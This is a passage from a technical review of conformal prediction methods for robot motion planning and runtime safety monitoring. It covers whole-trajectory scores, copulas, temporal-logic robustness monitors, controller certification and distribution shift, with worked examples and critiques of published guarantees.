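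A single score handles the random-offset pattern, which made separate calibration fail. The largest error in every recorded episode is 0.8 metres, so C is 0.8 metres and no step is a miss. However, the disc must then be 0.8 metres at all 100 steps.

A single score gives noticeably smaller radii than the union bound only when large errors at different steps tend to occur together, as they do for pedestrians. If the errors are independent across steps, the single score mainly reduces the number of episodes required.

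The same proof works for other ways of turning an episode into one number, but they can give much larger regions. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, tried the square root of the summed squared errors over all steps. A limit on this total allows the whole error to fall on any one step, so every disc has to be nearly as large as the total. On simulated particles forecast 25 steps ahead, this score gave regions with an average area of 7.21, compared with 1.08 for their own method, which sets a limit for each step.

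### When late errors are ten times early ones

The plain maximum gives every step the same radius, which can be far too large for steps with small errors. Suppose a forecast covers two steps. The error at the first is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 centimetres, the error at the second anywhere between 0 and 1 metre, and the two are independent. The larger error is nearly always the second. With δ = 0.05 and plenty of recordings, C is 95 centimetres, so the disc at the first step has a 95-centimetre radius although the error there never exceeds 10 centimetres. Its area is about 90 times what it needs to be, and a robot close to a pedestrian might have no permitted move.

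If we multiply the first error by ten before taking the maximum, both terms have the same range. The maximum is then at most c with probability c², and setting c² = 0.95 gives c = 0.975. The radii become 9.7 centimetres at the first step and 97 centimetres at the second, so the scaling shrinks the first radius by 85 centimetres and enlarges the second by 2.

A plain maximum works well for a robot that replans, because one-step-ahead errors are usually of similar size throughout the episode. A robot that fixes its path at the start needs the weights, because its errors usually grow the further ahead it forecasts.

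Cleaveland and colleagues therefore use the weighted maximum

S = max(w_1R_1, w_2R_2, …, w_TR_T).

The proof is unchanged, and S ≤ C now means that R_t ≤ C/w_t for every t. The disc at step t has radius C/w_t, so a smaller weight gives a larger disc.

### Fitting the weights

Cleaveland and colleagues split the recorded episodes into two parts. On the first, they look for non-negative weights w_1, …, w_T that sum to 1 and make the (1−δ)-quantile of the scores as small as possible. If the weights did not have to sum to 1, setting them all to zero would be optimal, which would make every score zero and every disc infinite.

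The condition also determines which discs the optimisation favours. Let r_t = C/w_t be the radius at step t. Since the weights sum to one, 1/C = 1/r_1 + … + 1/r_T, so minimising C maximises the sum of the reciprocal radii, which is dominated by the small radii. In the two-step example, the best weights are about 0.91 and 0.09, which give radii of 9.5 centimetres and 1 metre, and all the misses fall on the first step. A designer who cares more about the distant discs can choose a different objective without affecting the guarantee, which holds for any weights fixed in advance.

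Neither the maximum nor the quantile fits directly into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that solvers handle easily. Cleaveland and colleagues replace the maximum with linear inequalities that require each episode's score S_i to be at least w_tR_t for every t. S_i can then exceed the true maximum, but they prove that the optimal value stays the same, since raising a score can never lower the quantile.

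The quantile is the number q that minimises the sum, over all episodes, of (1−δ)(S_i − q) where the score S_i lies above q and δ(q − S_i) where it lies below. To avoid nesting this minimisation inside another optimisation, the method replaces it with its optimality conditions, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Most of these are linear, and the rest require that the product of two non-negative variables be zero. A problem with linear constraints and conditions of this type is called a linear complementarity program. On the pedestrian data described below, solving it took 0.2 seconds on average, against 0.5 seconds for an exact version with yes-or-no variables, and the two sets of weights were practically identical.

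C comes from the second part of the recordings, because optimising the weights on the first part makes the scores there too small, just as training makes a predictor's errors too small on its own training data. Once the weights are fixed, the scores from the second part and the score of the new episode are exchangeable.

### Results on pedestrians and a fighter jet

Cleaveland and colleagues compared the weighted maximum with the union bound at δ = 0.05. Their first test used 1,291 pedestrian trajectories simulated with ORCA, and a social LSTM forecast 20 steps over 2.5 seconds. They used 646 trajectories for calibration, including 50 for the weights, and the other 645 to measure coverage. They repeated the random split 100 times.

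In the second, a recurrent neural network predicted the altitude of a simulated F-16 over 25 steps, spanning 2.5 seconds, during a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground. Calibration used 1,000 trajectories and validation used 900.

| Test | Steps | Coverage with the weighted maximum | Coverage with the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA pedestrians | 20 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F-16 altitude | 25 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

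These are the shares of trajectories with no misses, averaged over the 100 repetitions. The weighted maximum stayed close to the requested 95%, and its regions were smaller in both tests. For the pedestrians, the weights in one split fell from 0.211 at the first step to 0.012 at the twentieth, so the last disc was about 18 times as wide as the first.

The union bound is so conservative because misses cluster in a few trajectories. With 646 calibration trajectories, its radius at each step is the largest error recorded there. A new error exceeds that radius with probability 1/647, so the expected number of missed steps per trajectory is about 0.03. But only 0.55% of the validation trajectories contained a miss, which implies that those trajectories missed at five or six steps on average. Misses probably also clustered in the planning test by Lindemann and colleagues.

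The reduction in size was greater for the pedestrians than for the jet. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors, and their quantile plots support this. The union bound takes its radius from the 99.75% quantile of each step's errors, while the weighted maximum uses only the 95% quantile of its score. The 99.75% quantile is twice the 95% quantile for exponentially distributed errors, but only 1.4 times as large for the length of a two-dimensional normally distributed error.

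The excess coverage of the union bound has one use, which is to protect against an unlucky calibration set. Across the 100 splits of the F-16 data, the weighted maximum had an average coverage of 95.3% with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points, so a good share of the calibration sets gave less than 95%. The union bound averaged 99.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so its coverage would hardly ever fall below the target.

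In the F-16 test, using 400 trajectories for the weights instead of 100 made the regions slightly smaller, but it left only 600 for C, and the coverage varied more from split to split.

### Copulas

A copula describes how several random quantities depend on each other, separately from how large each of them tends to be. For forecast errors, the copula C(u_1, …, u_T) is the probability that, at every step t, the error's percentile among the errors at that step is at most u_t. Its smallest possible value is 1 − (1−u_1) − … − (1−u_T), or zero if that is negative. This is the union bound, so estimating the actual copula from data should give smaller regions than the union bound does.

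Sun and Yu do this in CopulaCPTS. They split the calibration trajectories in half and use the first half to estimate the distribution of errors at each step. They use these distributions to convert each trajectory in the second half into T percentiles, one per step. Then they search for the thresholds u_1, …, u_T with the smallest sum such that at least a fraction 1−δ of these trajectories stays below the thresholds at all steps. The fraction is computed with the usual "+1" in the denominator. The radius at step t is the error whose percentile is u_t.

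Their theorem states that trajectory-level coverage is at least 1−δ for a calibration set of any size, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that the trajectories' lists of percentiles can be ranked, and lists of several numbers have no single order. For example, one trajectory may have the largest error at step 1 and another the largest at step 2.

Suppose the second half contains 19 trajectories, δ is 0.05, and the forecast has two steps with independent errors. All 19 trajectories must then stay below the thresholds, so the search sets each threshold at the largest percentile for that step. If the first half is large enough to estimate the percentiles well, a new trajectory stays below each threshold with probability 19/20, and below both with probability 0.95², or about 90%. With 20 independent steps, coverage would be about 36%. Coverage falls below 95% because the search uses the same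 trajectories to choose the thresholds and to certify them. The shortfall shrinks as the second half grows.

A simple repair is to require the same percentile at every step. Each trajectory's score is then a single number, its largest percentile, so the rank argument applies and the coverage guarantee is valid. Sun and Yu also tested this version on five forecasting tasks with a target of 90%. It covered 90.2% to 92.9% of trajectories, compared with 90.0% to 92.1% for separate thresholds, and the regions were of similar size.

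CopulaCPTS performed well in its paper's experiments with large calibration sets. One task used Argoverse, a data set of recorded vehicle movements, to forecast 30 steps over three seconds. A union-bound method covered 98.8% of trajectories. CopulaCPTS covered 90.2%, with regions 68% smaller in area according to the paper's results table, or 40% smaller according to its text. An earlier copula method by Messoudi and colleagues, which does not split the calibration data, covered less than 90% in four of the five tasks and only 86.9% in the worst.

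Small calibration sets were a problem for Sun and Yu, who had only 100 calibration series for forecasting daily COVID-19 cases 50 days ahead. Coverage fell below 90% in one of their three runs. The union bound offered no better formal guarantee with this little data. At δ = 0.10 and 50 steps, it needs 499 series to produce finite regions, so the finite regions reported for it have no 90% guarantee, even though their coverage was 95.4%.

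Cleaveland and colleagues object that copula methods need a lot of extra calibration data. This is because the methods use percentiles, and all errors larger than those in the first half of the calibration data get the same percentile. With 100 independent steps and δ = 0.05, the first half needs roughly 2,000 trajectories. Otherwise, more than 5% of new trajectories would exceed the recorded range at some step, and the region would have to be infinite. Far fewer trajectories are enough if errors at different steps rise and fall together. A weighted maximum doesn't have this limit, since a weight multiplies an error of any size.

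When an episode lasts longer than the forecast, Sun and Yu slide the forecast window forward and calibrate each position of the window. This covers each window separately, and they leave coverage of the whole sequence to future work. Reusing the copula from the first window is risky when the data change. On 14-day COVID-19 forecasts built from a seven-day model, coverage was 88.2% with the reused copula and 90.1% with a new copula for each window.

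### Bands around whole curves

Functional data analysis treats an entire curve, such as a trajectory, as one observation. *The Importance of Being a Band* (2021) draws a band around a predicted curve and calibrates the largest value of |error at time t| / s(t) over the time interval. The function s, called a modulation function, makes the band wider where curves vary more, so it plays the same role as 1/w_t. Any s chosen without looking at the calibration scores gives a valid band. In a simulation with 200,000 new curves, a band of constant width covered the curves much more often at some times than at others. With the standard deviation as s, coverage was close to 98% at every time.

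A robot may need several bands at once, for its position, speed and battery charge. *Conformal Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Data* (2021) scores a trajectory by its largest scaled error across all components and times. Separate 95% bands for position and for speed are narrower, but the probability that at least one curve leaves its band can be as high as 10%.

Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, apply the idea to the behaviour of an autonomous system itself. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends, partly by chance, on the current state and the chosen action. Their example is a personal robot that fetches breakfast from a cafeteria. They record runs of the robot under a fixed policy, and describe each run by a vector with one number per step, such as the reward received so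 far. The simplest version of their method works in three steps:

1. From the first m runs, compute the mean and the standard deviation of the number at each step.
2. Score each remaining run by its largest deviation from the mean, in units of that step's standard deviation.
3. Take the usual ranked score β. The band at each step is the mean plus or minus β standard deviations.

Two runs are technically enough for the first step, and there is no optimisation. A second version adapts the band to the starting state. It uses the starting state to estimate a lower and an upper limit at each step by quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile instead of an average. It then corrects these limits with a calibration over whole runs.

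The resulting band depends on the starting state, but the guarantee is still marginal, so failures can be concentrated in one group of starting states, such as icy mornings. Dietterich and Hostetler suggest a heuristic check for such concentration. They also found that coverage was below the target for many individual calibration sets, and offer a variant that replaces the ranked score with an upper confidence bound on the quantile, which widens the band.

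### Scores for whole plans

Some planners produce a complete trajectory at once, which makes a whole-trajectory score the obvious choice. Diffusion models, for example, start from random noise and gradually remove it until a plan remains. *Diffusion Model for Planning* (2024), a literature review, describes PlanCP, which combines these models with conformal prediction. For a guarantee on the executed path, the score could be the largest weighted distance between the plan and the path the robot took. The recorded plans would have to come from the same model, robot and mix of tasks as in deployment, so a retrained model would need new recordings.

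*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates a threshold on the discrepancy between the trajectory that a simplified model predicts for the robot and the true one. The planner tightens its constraints by this threshold, so a solution for the simplified model is also safe for the real robot with the chosen probability. This addresses a difficulty that Lindemann and colleagues met in CARLA, where the car did not move as the planner's bicycle model predicted. The guarantee requires the new planning problem to come from the same distribution as the ones used in calibration.

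All of these methods assume that the recorded episodes are exchangeable with the new one. The table compares their other requirements for 100 steps and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Episodes needed to fix the shape of the regions | Episodes needed for the final calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Separate radii with the union bound | None | 1,999 |
| Largest error | None | 19 |
| Weighted maximum | A separate set (50 in the pedestrian test) | 19 |
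| Largest error in standard deviations | At least 2, in practice many more | 19 |
| Largest percentile (copula) | Up to about 2,000 if steps are independent | 19 |

### Between the sampling times

Every score so far, except the functional bands, is a maximum over recorded time steps. A robot that records positions once a second can enter and leave a pedestrian's safety distance between two recordings without affecting any of these scores. Functional bands avoid this in theory by using the whole curve, but sensors record only points on it.

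*Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (Alvarez, Sesia and colleagues, 2026) extends the regions to all times in the episode. The method first calibrates the largest scaled error at the sampling times, which gives a radius r_k at each sampling time t_k. It also requires a limit L on how fast the state can change. Any object with a maximum speed satisfies this requirement, but erratic processes such as Brownian motion do not.

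Suppose that nobody in the square moves faster than L = 2 metres per second. If a pedestrian is within r_k of her predicted position at time t_k, then at a later time t she is within r_k + L(t − t_k) of that position. If she is also within r_{k+1} of her predicted position at the next sample time t_{k+1}, then at time t between the two samples she is within r_{k+1} + L(t_{k+1} − t) of that position. The region at time t is the overlap of these two discs. Midway between samples, each disc's radius has grown by 12.5 centimetres if the samples are an eighth of a second apart, and by a metre if they are a second apart.

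If all the discs cover at the sampling times and the speed limit holds, the trajectory can't leave the region at any time. If the speed limit always holds, the guarantee therefore remains 1−δ for the entire continuous episode.

An engineer who doesn't know L has to estimate it from sampled data, which make trajectories look slower than they are. A pedestrian who darts forward and back within a second shows no movement in samples taken once a second. Alvarez and colleagues measure the difference between the highest speed in densely sampled calibration trajectories and the highest speed in a sparse subsample of the same trajectories. They assume that the dense samples tend to underestimate the true highest speed by less than this difference. They calibrate the dense estimate and the difference separately, and add the two thresholds to get L. If this estimate can fail with probability α, the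 guarantee becomes 1−δ−α.

No one can check the assumption directly, because the true maximum speed is never observed. For smooth trajectories whose true maximum speed exceeds the sparse estimate, Alvarez and colleagues prove that the hidden difference becomes the smaller of the two once the dense samples are close enough together, but they don't say how close. They recommend testing the assumption by treating a very dense sample as the truth. A variant that calibrates the sum of the dense estimate and the difference as one number gives a tighter L, but its assumption held less often in their experiments.

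In their main experiment, an object moved along a line under random disturbances. They sampled its position at nine times over ten time units, used 200 calibration trajectories, and set a 90% coverage target, splitting the allowed 10% error equally between the sampling times and L. Average coverage over the continuous interval was 95%. All the estimates of L were too high, so the 5% reserved for L was never used. However, the simulation capped the object's speed and every trajectory reached the cap, so the quantity to be estimated was the same in all of them. Pedestrians would be a harder test because some walk and others run.

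Sampling times can also be random, for example when a tracker loses packets or one pedestrian hides another. If the engineer doesn't know the next episode's sampling times in advance, they can't place the discs. One solution, by Alvarez and colleagues, is to compute the largest error that the nearby samples and the speed limit allow at every moment of a calibration trajectory, and score the trajectory by the largest of these errors over the whole interval. The resulting regions don't require the new episode's sampling times, but they are wide where the calibration samples were sparse. Another solution applies the dense-versus-sparse comparison to the forecast errors themselves. It doesn't require a speed limit. If the assumption about the hidden difference still holds, it also remains valid when the sampling depends on the trajectory, as when a tracker loses people exactly when they start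 to run.

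## Can the safety property itself be calibrated?

The regions discussed so far surround the pedestrians' positions, but the safety requirement is about the robot's distance from them. A disc guards against forecast errors in every direction, although an error only matters if it brings a pedestrian closer to the robot than predicted. Whether the robot keeps its distance throughout an episode depends only on its closest approach, so an engineer can express the requirement as a single number per episode and calibrate that number directly.

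### Temporal logic and robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for properties of sequences of states. Its basic unit is the predicate, a condition that holds when a function h of the state is at least zero. For the robot, h could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus 0.5 metres. Operators such as "always" and "eventually" extend predicates over time. "Always keep the distance" requires h ≥ 0 at every step of an interval, and "reach the goal by time b" requires the robot to be at the goal at some step up to b.

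Each formula also has a robustness score, written ρ, which measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates it.

| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| Predicate at step t | h at step t |
| Not A | Minus the score of A |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| Always A, from step a to step b | The smallest score of A over these steps |
| Eventually A, from step a to step b | The largest score of A over these steps |

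Suppose that the robot crosses the square in five steps and counts as having arrived when it is within 1 metre of the goal.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest pedestrian (m) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Margin: distance − 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Margin: 1 − distance to goal | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

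"Always keep the distance" has a score of 0.2, the smallest margin in the third row. "Reach the goal by step 5" has a score of 0.5, the largest margin in the last row. The two requirements have a combined score of 0.2. If the deadline were step 4, the second score would be −1, because the robot was still a metre too far from the goal.

A trajectory satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative; a score of zero is inconclusive. For "always", one bad step makes the whole score negative, so a lower bound above zero on this score rules out a violation at any step.

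The units affect the size of the score but not its sign. If a formula combines a distance in metres with a speed in metres per second, changing the speed to kilometres per hour can change which margin is smallest. The designer should scale the predicates before calibrating.

### The direct method

Testing before deployment may establish that 99% of runs satisfy a property. Runtime verification means watching a run while it happens, in order to recognise the other 1% early. In their monitor, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, predict the rest of the run from its first t steps and calibrate the error in the predicted robustness:

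1. Cut each calibration trajectory off at step t and predict the remaining steps.
2. Compute the robustness of the observed steps followed by the predicted ones. Call this ρ̂. Compute the true robustness ρ from the complete recording.
3. Score the trajectory by the gap ρ̂ − ρ, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic.
4. Let C be the ⌈(n+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest of the n gaps.

By the rank argument, a new run satisfies ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C with probability at least 1−δ. The monitor outputs "safe" if ρ̂ > C. With C = 0.35 metres and a predicted closest margin of 0.5 metres, the lower bound is 0.15 metres, so the monitor outputs "safe". If the predictor is usually pessimistic, C can be negative, and the monitor may output "safe" even when the predicted margin is slightly below zero.

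For the distance requirement, the gap can't exceed the largest forecast error of the episode, because an error of one metre changes a margin by at most one metre. C is therefore never larger than the single radius obtained by using the largest error as the score on the same recordings. It is usually smaller, since a pedestrian who unexpectedly walks away from the robot adds nothing to the gap.

When the property changes, the monitor needs a new calibration but not a new predictor. Lindemann and colleagues used this in CARLA, where a car followed a long left turn. They tested two lane-keeping controllers, one that imitates an expert and one that uses a control barrier function, which defines the states the controller must not leave. The first property required the car to stay within 2.25 of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The second required that, whenever the deviation reached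 1.25, it drop below 1.25 within five seconds and stay there for five seconds. In the logic, this means that at each moment either the deviation is below 1.25 or such a recovery follows.

For each controller, they used 200 calibration trajectories and 100 test trajectories, with δ = 0.05.

| Controller and property | Test runs with gap at most C | Test runs with a false "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, stay within 2.25 | 95 | 1 |
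| Barrier function, stay within 2.25 | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation, recover in time | 98 | 1 |
| Barrier function, recover in time | 92 | 2 |

The 92 is below the nominal 95, but with 100 test runs and a single calibration set of 200, a difference this size could easily arise by chance.

### The indirect method

Lindemann and colleagues also describe a method that starts from state regions. It predicts the next H states and calibrates a radius for each at level δ/H, using the union bound. Within each region, it finds the worst value of every predicate. For the distance requirement, this is the predicted margin minus the radius. It combines these values using the rules for robustness scores, and the monitor outputs "safe" if the result is positive.

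This works only for formulas without "not", because negation flips the sign of the score and so turns a lower bound for A into an upper bound for "not A". However, every formula has an equivalent without negations. For example, "not closer than 0.5 metres" becomes "at least 0.5 metres away".

They compared both methods on a simulated F-16 during a ground-avoidance manoeuvre. The property required the aircraft to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). They trained a recurrent neural network on 1,520 trajectories to predict the altitude and calibrated on another 5,680, again with δ = 0.05.

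The direct method needs 19 calibration trajectories, and with 5,680 its threshold C is the 284th largest gap. The indirect method needs 200/0.05 − 1 = 3,999, and with 5,680 its radius at each step is the largest error recorded at that step. The gap was at most C in 96 of the 100 test runs, and neither method produced a false "safe". The indirect method's lower bounds on robustness were visibly lower. In CARLA, Lindemann and colleagues ran only the direct method because data were scarce. At δ = 0.05, 200 trajectories are enough for state regions over at most ten future steps.

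The indirect method, however, can show why it didn't output "safe". In the same situation, the direct method gives the engineer only a bound on the overall score, say −0.1. State regions also identify the predicate and step at fault, for example the second pedestrian at step 37, and a planner can use this information to slow down in time.

State regions can give the better bound in an individual episode. Suppose the robot passes closest to a pedestrian at the next step, where the region's radius is 10 centimetres, and is far from everyone afterwards. The indirect method subtracts 10 centimetres from the margin, whereas the direct method subtracts the same C in every episode, and C also allows for episodes in which the closest approach comes much later and is harder to predict.

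Most of the indirect method's conservatism comes from the union bound, which a single score per trajectory avoids. One variant in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) calibrates a weighted maximum of the position errors, dividing each error by the largest seen at that step in separate data. Another variant applies the same scaling directly to the margin of each predicate at each step, so it doesn't have to search a region for the worst state. Both variants still give a separate lower bound for every predicate and step. On a simulated robot arm, both gave higher bounds on robustness than the union-bound method.

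### How often is a "safe" verdict wrong?

A false "safe" requires ρ̂ > C and a violation, so ρ ≤ 0, in the same run. The gap ρ̂ − ρ is then larger than C, which happens with probability at most δ. Hence

P(the monitor outputs "safe" and the run violates the property) ≤ δ.

An operator who relies on the monitor wants to know a different probability, that of a violation given the output "safe". The bound on this probability can be much larger:

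P(violation | "safe") = P("safe" and violation) / P("safe") ≤ δ / P("safe").

Suppose a robot has a fixed route across the square, and the operator sends it off only if the monitor outputs "safe". The calibration recordings show only pedestrians, who don't react to the robot, so the engineer can compute the margin of the route in each recording without driving it. Of 1,000 occasions:

- In 900, the square is crowded. The predicted robustness is −0.1, and this is exactly right.
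- In 60, the square is empty and stays empty. The predicted and the true robustness are both 1.0.
- In 40, the square looks equally empty, but a child runs out from behind a van. The predicted robustness is 1.0 and the true one is −0.2.

The gap is zero in 96% of cases and 1.2 in the other 4%, so with δ = 0.05 and plenty of calibration data, C is zero. The monitor outputs "safe" on the 100 of 1,000 occasions when the square looks empty, and 40 of those outputs are false. That is 4% of all occasions, within the 5% the guarantee allows. But the robot makes only 100 trips, so it comes too close to a child on 40% of them. This rate is consistent with the bound δ/P("safe"), which is 0.05/0.1 = 50%.

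Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem differently, saying that if ρ̂ > C, the system satisfies the property with probability at least 1−δ. They specify in a footnote that they mean unconditional probabilities. But the unconditional probability of satisfying the property is one fixed number, 6% in this example, and can't depend on the prediction in a particular run. Their proof establishes the joint bound above, but it doesn't show that a run with a "safe" verdict has a 95% chance of being safe.

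The CARLA counts are also joint. The monitor gave two false "safe" verdicts in 100 runs, so 2% of its "safe" verdicts were wrong if it output "safe" in every run, and 4% if it did so in half of them.

A partial remedy is to choose a cut-off before calibrating, such as ρ̂ > 0.5, and calibrate only on the recordings that pass it. New cases that pass the same cut-off are exchangeable with these recordings, so the guarantee holds within this group. In the example, 40% of the group have a gap of 1.2, so C becomes 1.2 and the monitor never outputs "safe", which is the right result for this route. At δ = 0.05, the group must contain at least 19 recordings, so if only one recording in ten passes the cut-off, about 190 recordings are needed in total.

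The theorem also fixes the step t at which the monitor checks for safety (step 230 in the F-16 test). If the monitor checks at every step, each check has its own chance of a false "safe", and these chances add up over the episode. An engineer can avoid this by scoring each recording on its largest gap across all the checks. A single threshold then keeps the probability of any false "safe" in the episode at or below δ. Adjusting the threshold during the run, as online methods do, gives a different kind of guarantee.

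### Certification without a predictor

Before deployment, an engineer can do without the predictor by fixing the controller, running the complete system N times from starting states drawn as in deployment, and recording the smallest margin in each run. If the simulated surroundings react to the controller as the real ones would, the recorded margins already reflect those reactions.

With N = 99 and δ = 0.05, take the fifth smallest of the 99 margins. By the rank argument, a new run has a smallest margin at or above this value with probability at least 95%. If the fifth smallest margin is positive, at most four runs failed, and the controller passes. In general, if k of N runs fail, the smallest δ for which the controller passes is

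δ = (k+1)/(N+1).

This is also a bound on a joint probability. The chance that the controller passes and its next run fails is at most δ. A controller that fails in 10% of runs passes the 99-run test with probability 2.5%, and it still fails in 10% of runs after passing. On average, one in 40 such controllers passes.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use this type of certificate. According to their theorem, the probability that the controller is safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1, whose mean is 1 − (k+1)/(N+1). Their proof sets δ to (k+1)/(N+1) after counting the failures, although conformal prediction requires a δ fixed in advance. The formula is still a reasonable estimate of the failure probability, because its average over many sets of N runs is slightly higher than the true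 value. For an individual set, it can be too low. If the true failure probability is 10% and N = 99, this happens in about one set in three.

The 5% quantile of the Beta distribution is still useful as the standard exact lower confidence limit for a success probability, known as the Clopper–Pearson limit. With two failures in 50 runs, the formula gives a failure probability of 3/51, or 5.9%, but a safety claim should use the 95% upper confidence limit, which is 12.1%.

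Tabbara and colleagues certify a safety filter, a component that overrides a controller's actions when they become dangerous. In their simulation, a car must overtake a slower vehicle while another approaches from the opposite direction. The nominal controller ignores both vehicles. A neural network estimates the safety value of each state, which is the smallest safety margin the car would reach from there under the best possible driving. When the value of the next state is no longer positive, a learned safe policy takes over.

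Because the network can overestimate this value, Tabbara and colleagues first calibrate it on 10,000 states, each from a different run. The score is the amount by which the network overestimated the margin that the safe policy then achieved. The filter subtracts the resulting threshold from the value and so switches earlier. This gives a guarantee for each state separately, and only if the filter encounters states like those in the calibration set. They acknowledge that switching earlier changes which states the car visits, so they certify the finished controller on complete runs.

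The nominal controller alone violated the safety requirement in 46% of 50 test runs. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters from different random starting points, and with δ = 0.06 the violation rates were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22%. The filter with the 22% rate had the largest calibrated threshold, so it was the most cautious by design. They suggest that it handed over to the safe policy so early that the policy met situations unlike those in its training. This problem shows up in runs of the whole system but can't be detected by calibrating on individual states.

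They also combined the five filters. The nominal controller keeps driving unless all five predict danger, in which case the most confident filter's safe policy takes over. When the choice of filter was reviewed at every step, the violation rate was 4%, compared with an average of 8% for the individual filters and 2% for the best of them. With only 50 runs, the difference between 2% and 4% is a single run. The combination rule is also permissive, since one overoptimistic filter is enough to keep the nominal controller driving. The certificate is still valid because it depends only on how the finished system behaves, and it narrows as the number of certification runs grows.

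*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (Xu, Serry and colleagues, 2025) likewise adds a conformal check after training, because its training method makes safe tracking more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Counting failures doesn't show why a run failed or how to improve the controller. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, therefore include a model of the system's dynamics in the certificate. They train a neural network to imitate the unknown dynamics and calibrate its errors over whole trajectories with the weighted maximum of Cleaveland and colleagues. For each step, reachability analysis then computes a set containing every state the system can reach while the model's errors stay within their calibrated limits. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state over K steps, every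 run within the limits is safe. A further statistical bound accounts for the unknown distribution of starting states. The aim is to guarantee for the whole episode that, with at least a chosen probability, all states from step 0 to step K are safe.

Ma and colleagues also use this analysis in training. Another network approximates the calibrated limits, so the training algorithm can adjust the policy to pass the safety check for more steps. They tested the approach in seven settings, which involved balancing a pole on a cart, lane following, drones and navigation among obstacles. They report stronger provable guarantees than existing safe reinforcement learning methods, with high average reward. However, what the analysis can certify depends on the model, because the sets must allow for every error within the limits and can grow with each step. If the sets reach an unsafe state, the analysis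 can't certify the policy, even if the policy would never fail in practice.

### When deployment differs from the recordings

All these guarantees need new runs to come from the same distribution as the recordings. Zhao and colleagues relax this requirement for the monitors. Their method needs a limit ε on the distance between the two distributions, for which one choice is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the distributions assign to any event. If this distance is at most ε, an event with probability 1% in the recordings has probability at most 1% + ε in deployment. The engineer can therefore calibrate at δ−ε instead of δ:

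P(gap > C in deployment) ≤ P(gap > C in the recordings) + ε ≤ (δ−ε) + ε = δ.

The number of calibration trajectories needed for a finite threshold rises from 1/δ − 1 to 1/(δ−ε) − 1. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.04, that is 99 instead of 19. If ε is as large as δ, no amount of data gives a finite threshold. The union bound is much more restrictive because it requires ε < δ/H at each of the H steps. In the robot arm experiment, δ was 0.2, H was 13 and the estimated ε was 0.076, well above 0.2/13 ≈ 0.015, so only a single score for all steps gives a finite threshold.

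Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated F-16 altitude curve with random noise, whose standard deviation was 3 feet in the recordings and 3.5 feet in deployment. They estimated ε at 0.142. With δ = 0.2 and 2,000 calibration trajectories, the correction moves the threshold from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest gap. In 50 repetitions, the direct method reached 80% coverage only with this correction. The indirect variants reached it without the correction because they were conservative enough to make up for the shift. That margin is a by-product of the method and is not guaranteed to be enough for a larger shift.

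In the second test, a robot arm had to pick up a box, show it to a human inspector and put it down at a target, moving slowly whenever the box was near the inspector. The box started somewhere in a square 20 centimetres wide, which shifted by one centimetre in each of two directions in deployment. The old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the total variation distance is about 0.10. Correcting for the full shift uses up half of this test's δ = 0.2 and would be impossible at δ = 0.05. The robust indirect methods all covered more than the required 80% of runs.

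The values of ε in both experiments are smaller than the shift between whole trajectories, because Zhao and colleagues estimated them from the scores. A score can't shift more than the trajectories it comes from, and it often shifts much less. For the F-16, the distance between the distributions of complete noisy trajectories is about 0.7, which would rule out any guarantee at δ = 0.2. Estimating ε from the scores makes the method usable, but it requires runs from deployment. Zhao and colleagues used 800 to 1,000 of these, enough for an engineer to calibrate on them directly without a correction. They use the estimates only to validate their algorithms and treat ε as a tuning parameter in practice, so the guarantee depends on the engineer choosing a large enough ε.

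In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the monitors to groups of robots, such as drone swarms. Their logic adds spatial operators, so a formula can require every drone to stay within two communication links of one that is high enough to see the base. The sign of the robustness score still shows whether the formula holds, so the calibration works as before. One shift they consider is a hostile drone that joins the swarm only in deployment. If it appears in a fraction q of the episodes and the other episodes follow the recorded distribution, the total variation distance is at most q, whatever the drone does. At δ = 0.05, the correction can therefore handle a hostile drone that appears in fewer than 5% of episodes.

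## What does adaptive conformal inference guarantee within one episode?

All the methods so far need recorded episodes that resemble the new one, or a limit on how much they can differ from it. A robot sent to an unfamiliar square has neither. It has only the current run, in which it forecasts pedestrians' positions, sees a moment later where they went, and can compute its error. The errors may also change during the run.

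Gibbs and Candès developed ACI for this situation, a single stream of data whose distribution changes. They tested it on forecasts of daily stock volatility, aiming for 90% coverage. With a fixed failure level, coverage over two-year windows moved far from 90% for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With ACI, coverage stayed within the range expected by chance if each day independently had a 10% probability of a miss.

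### The update and its bound

ACI keeps the rank rule of split conformal prediction, but takes the scores from earlier steps of the same run and replaces δ with a level δ_t that changes at every step:

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − M_t).

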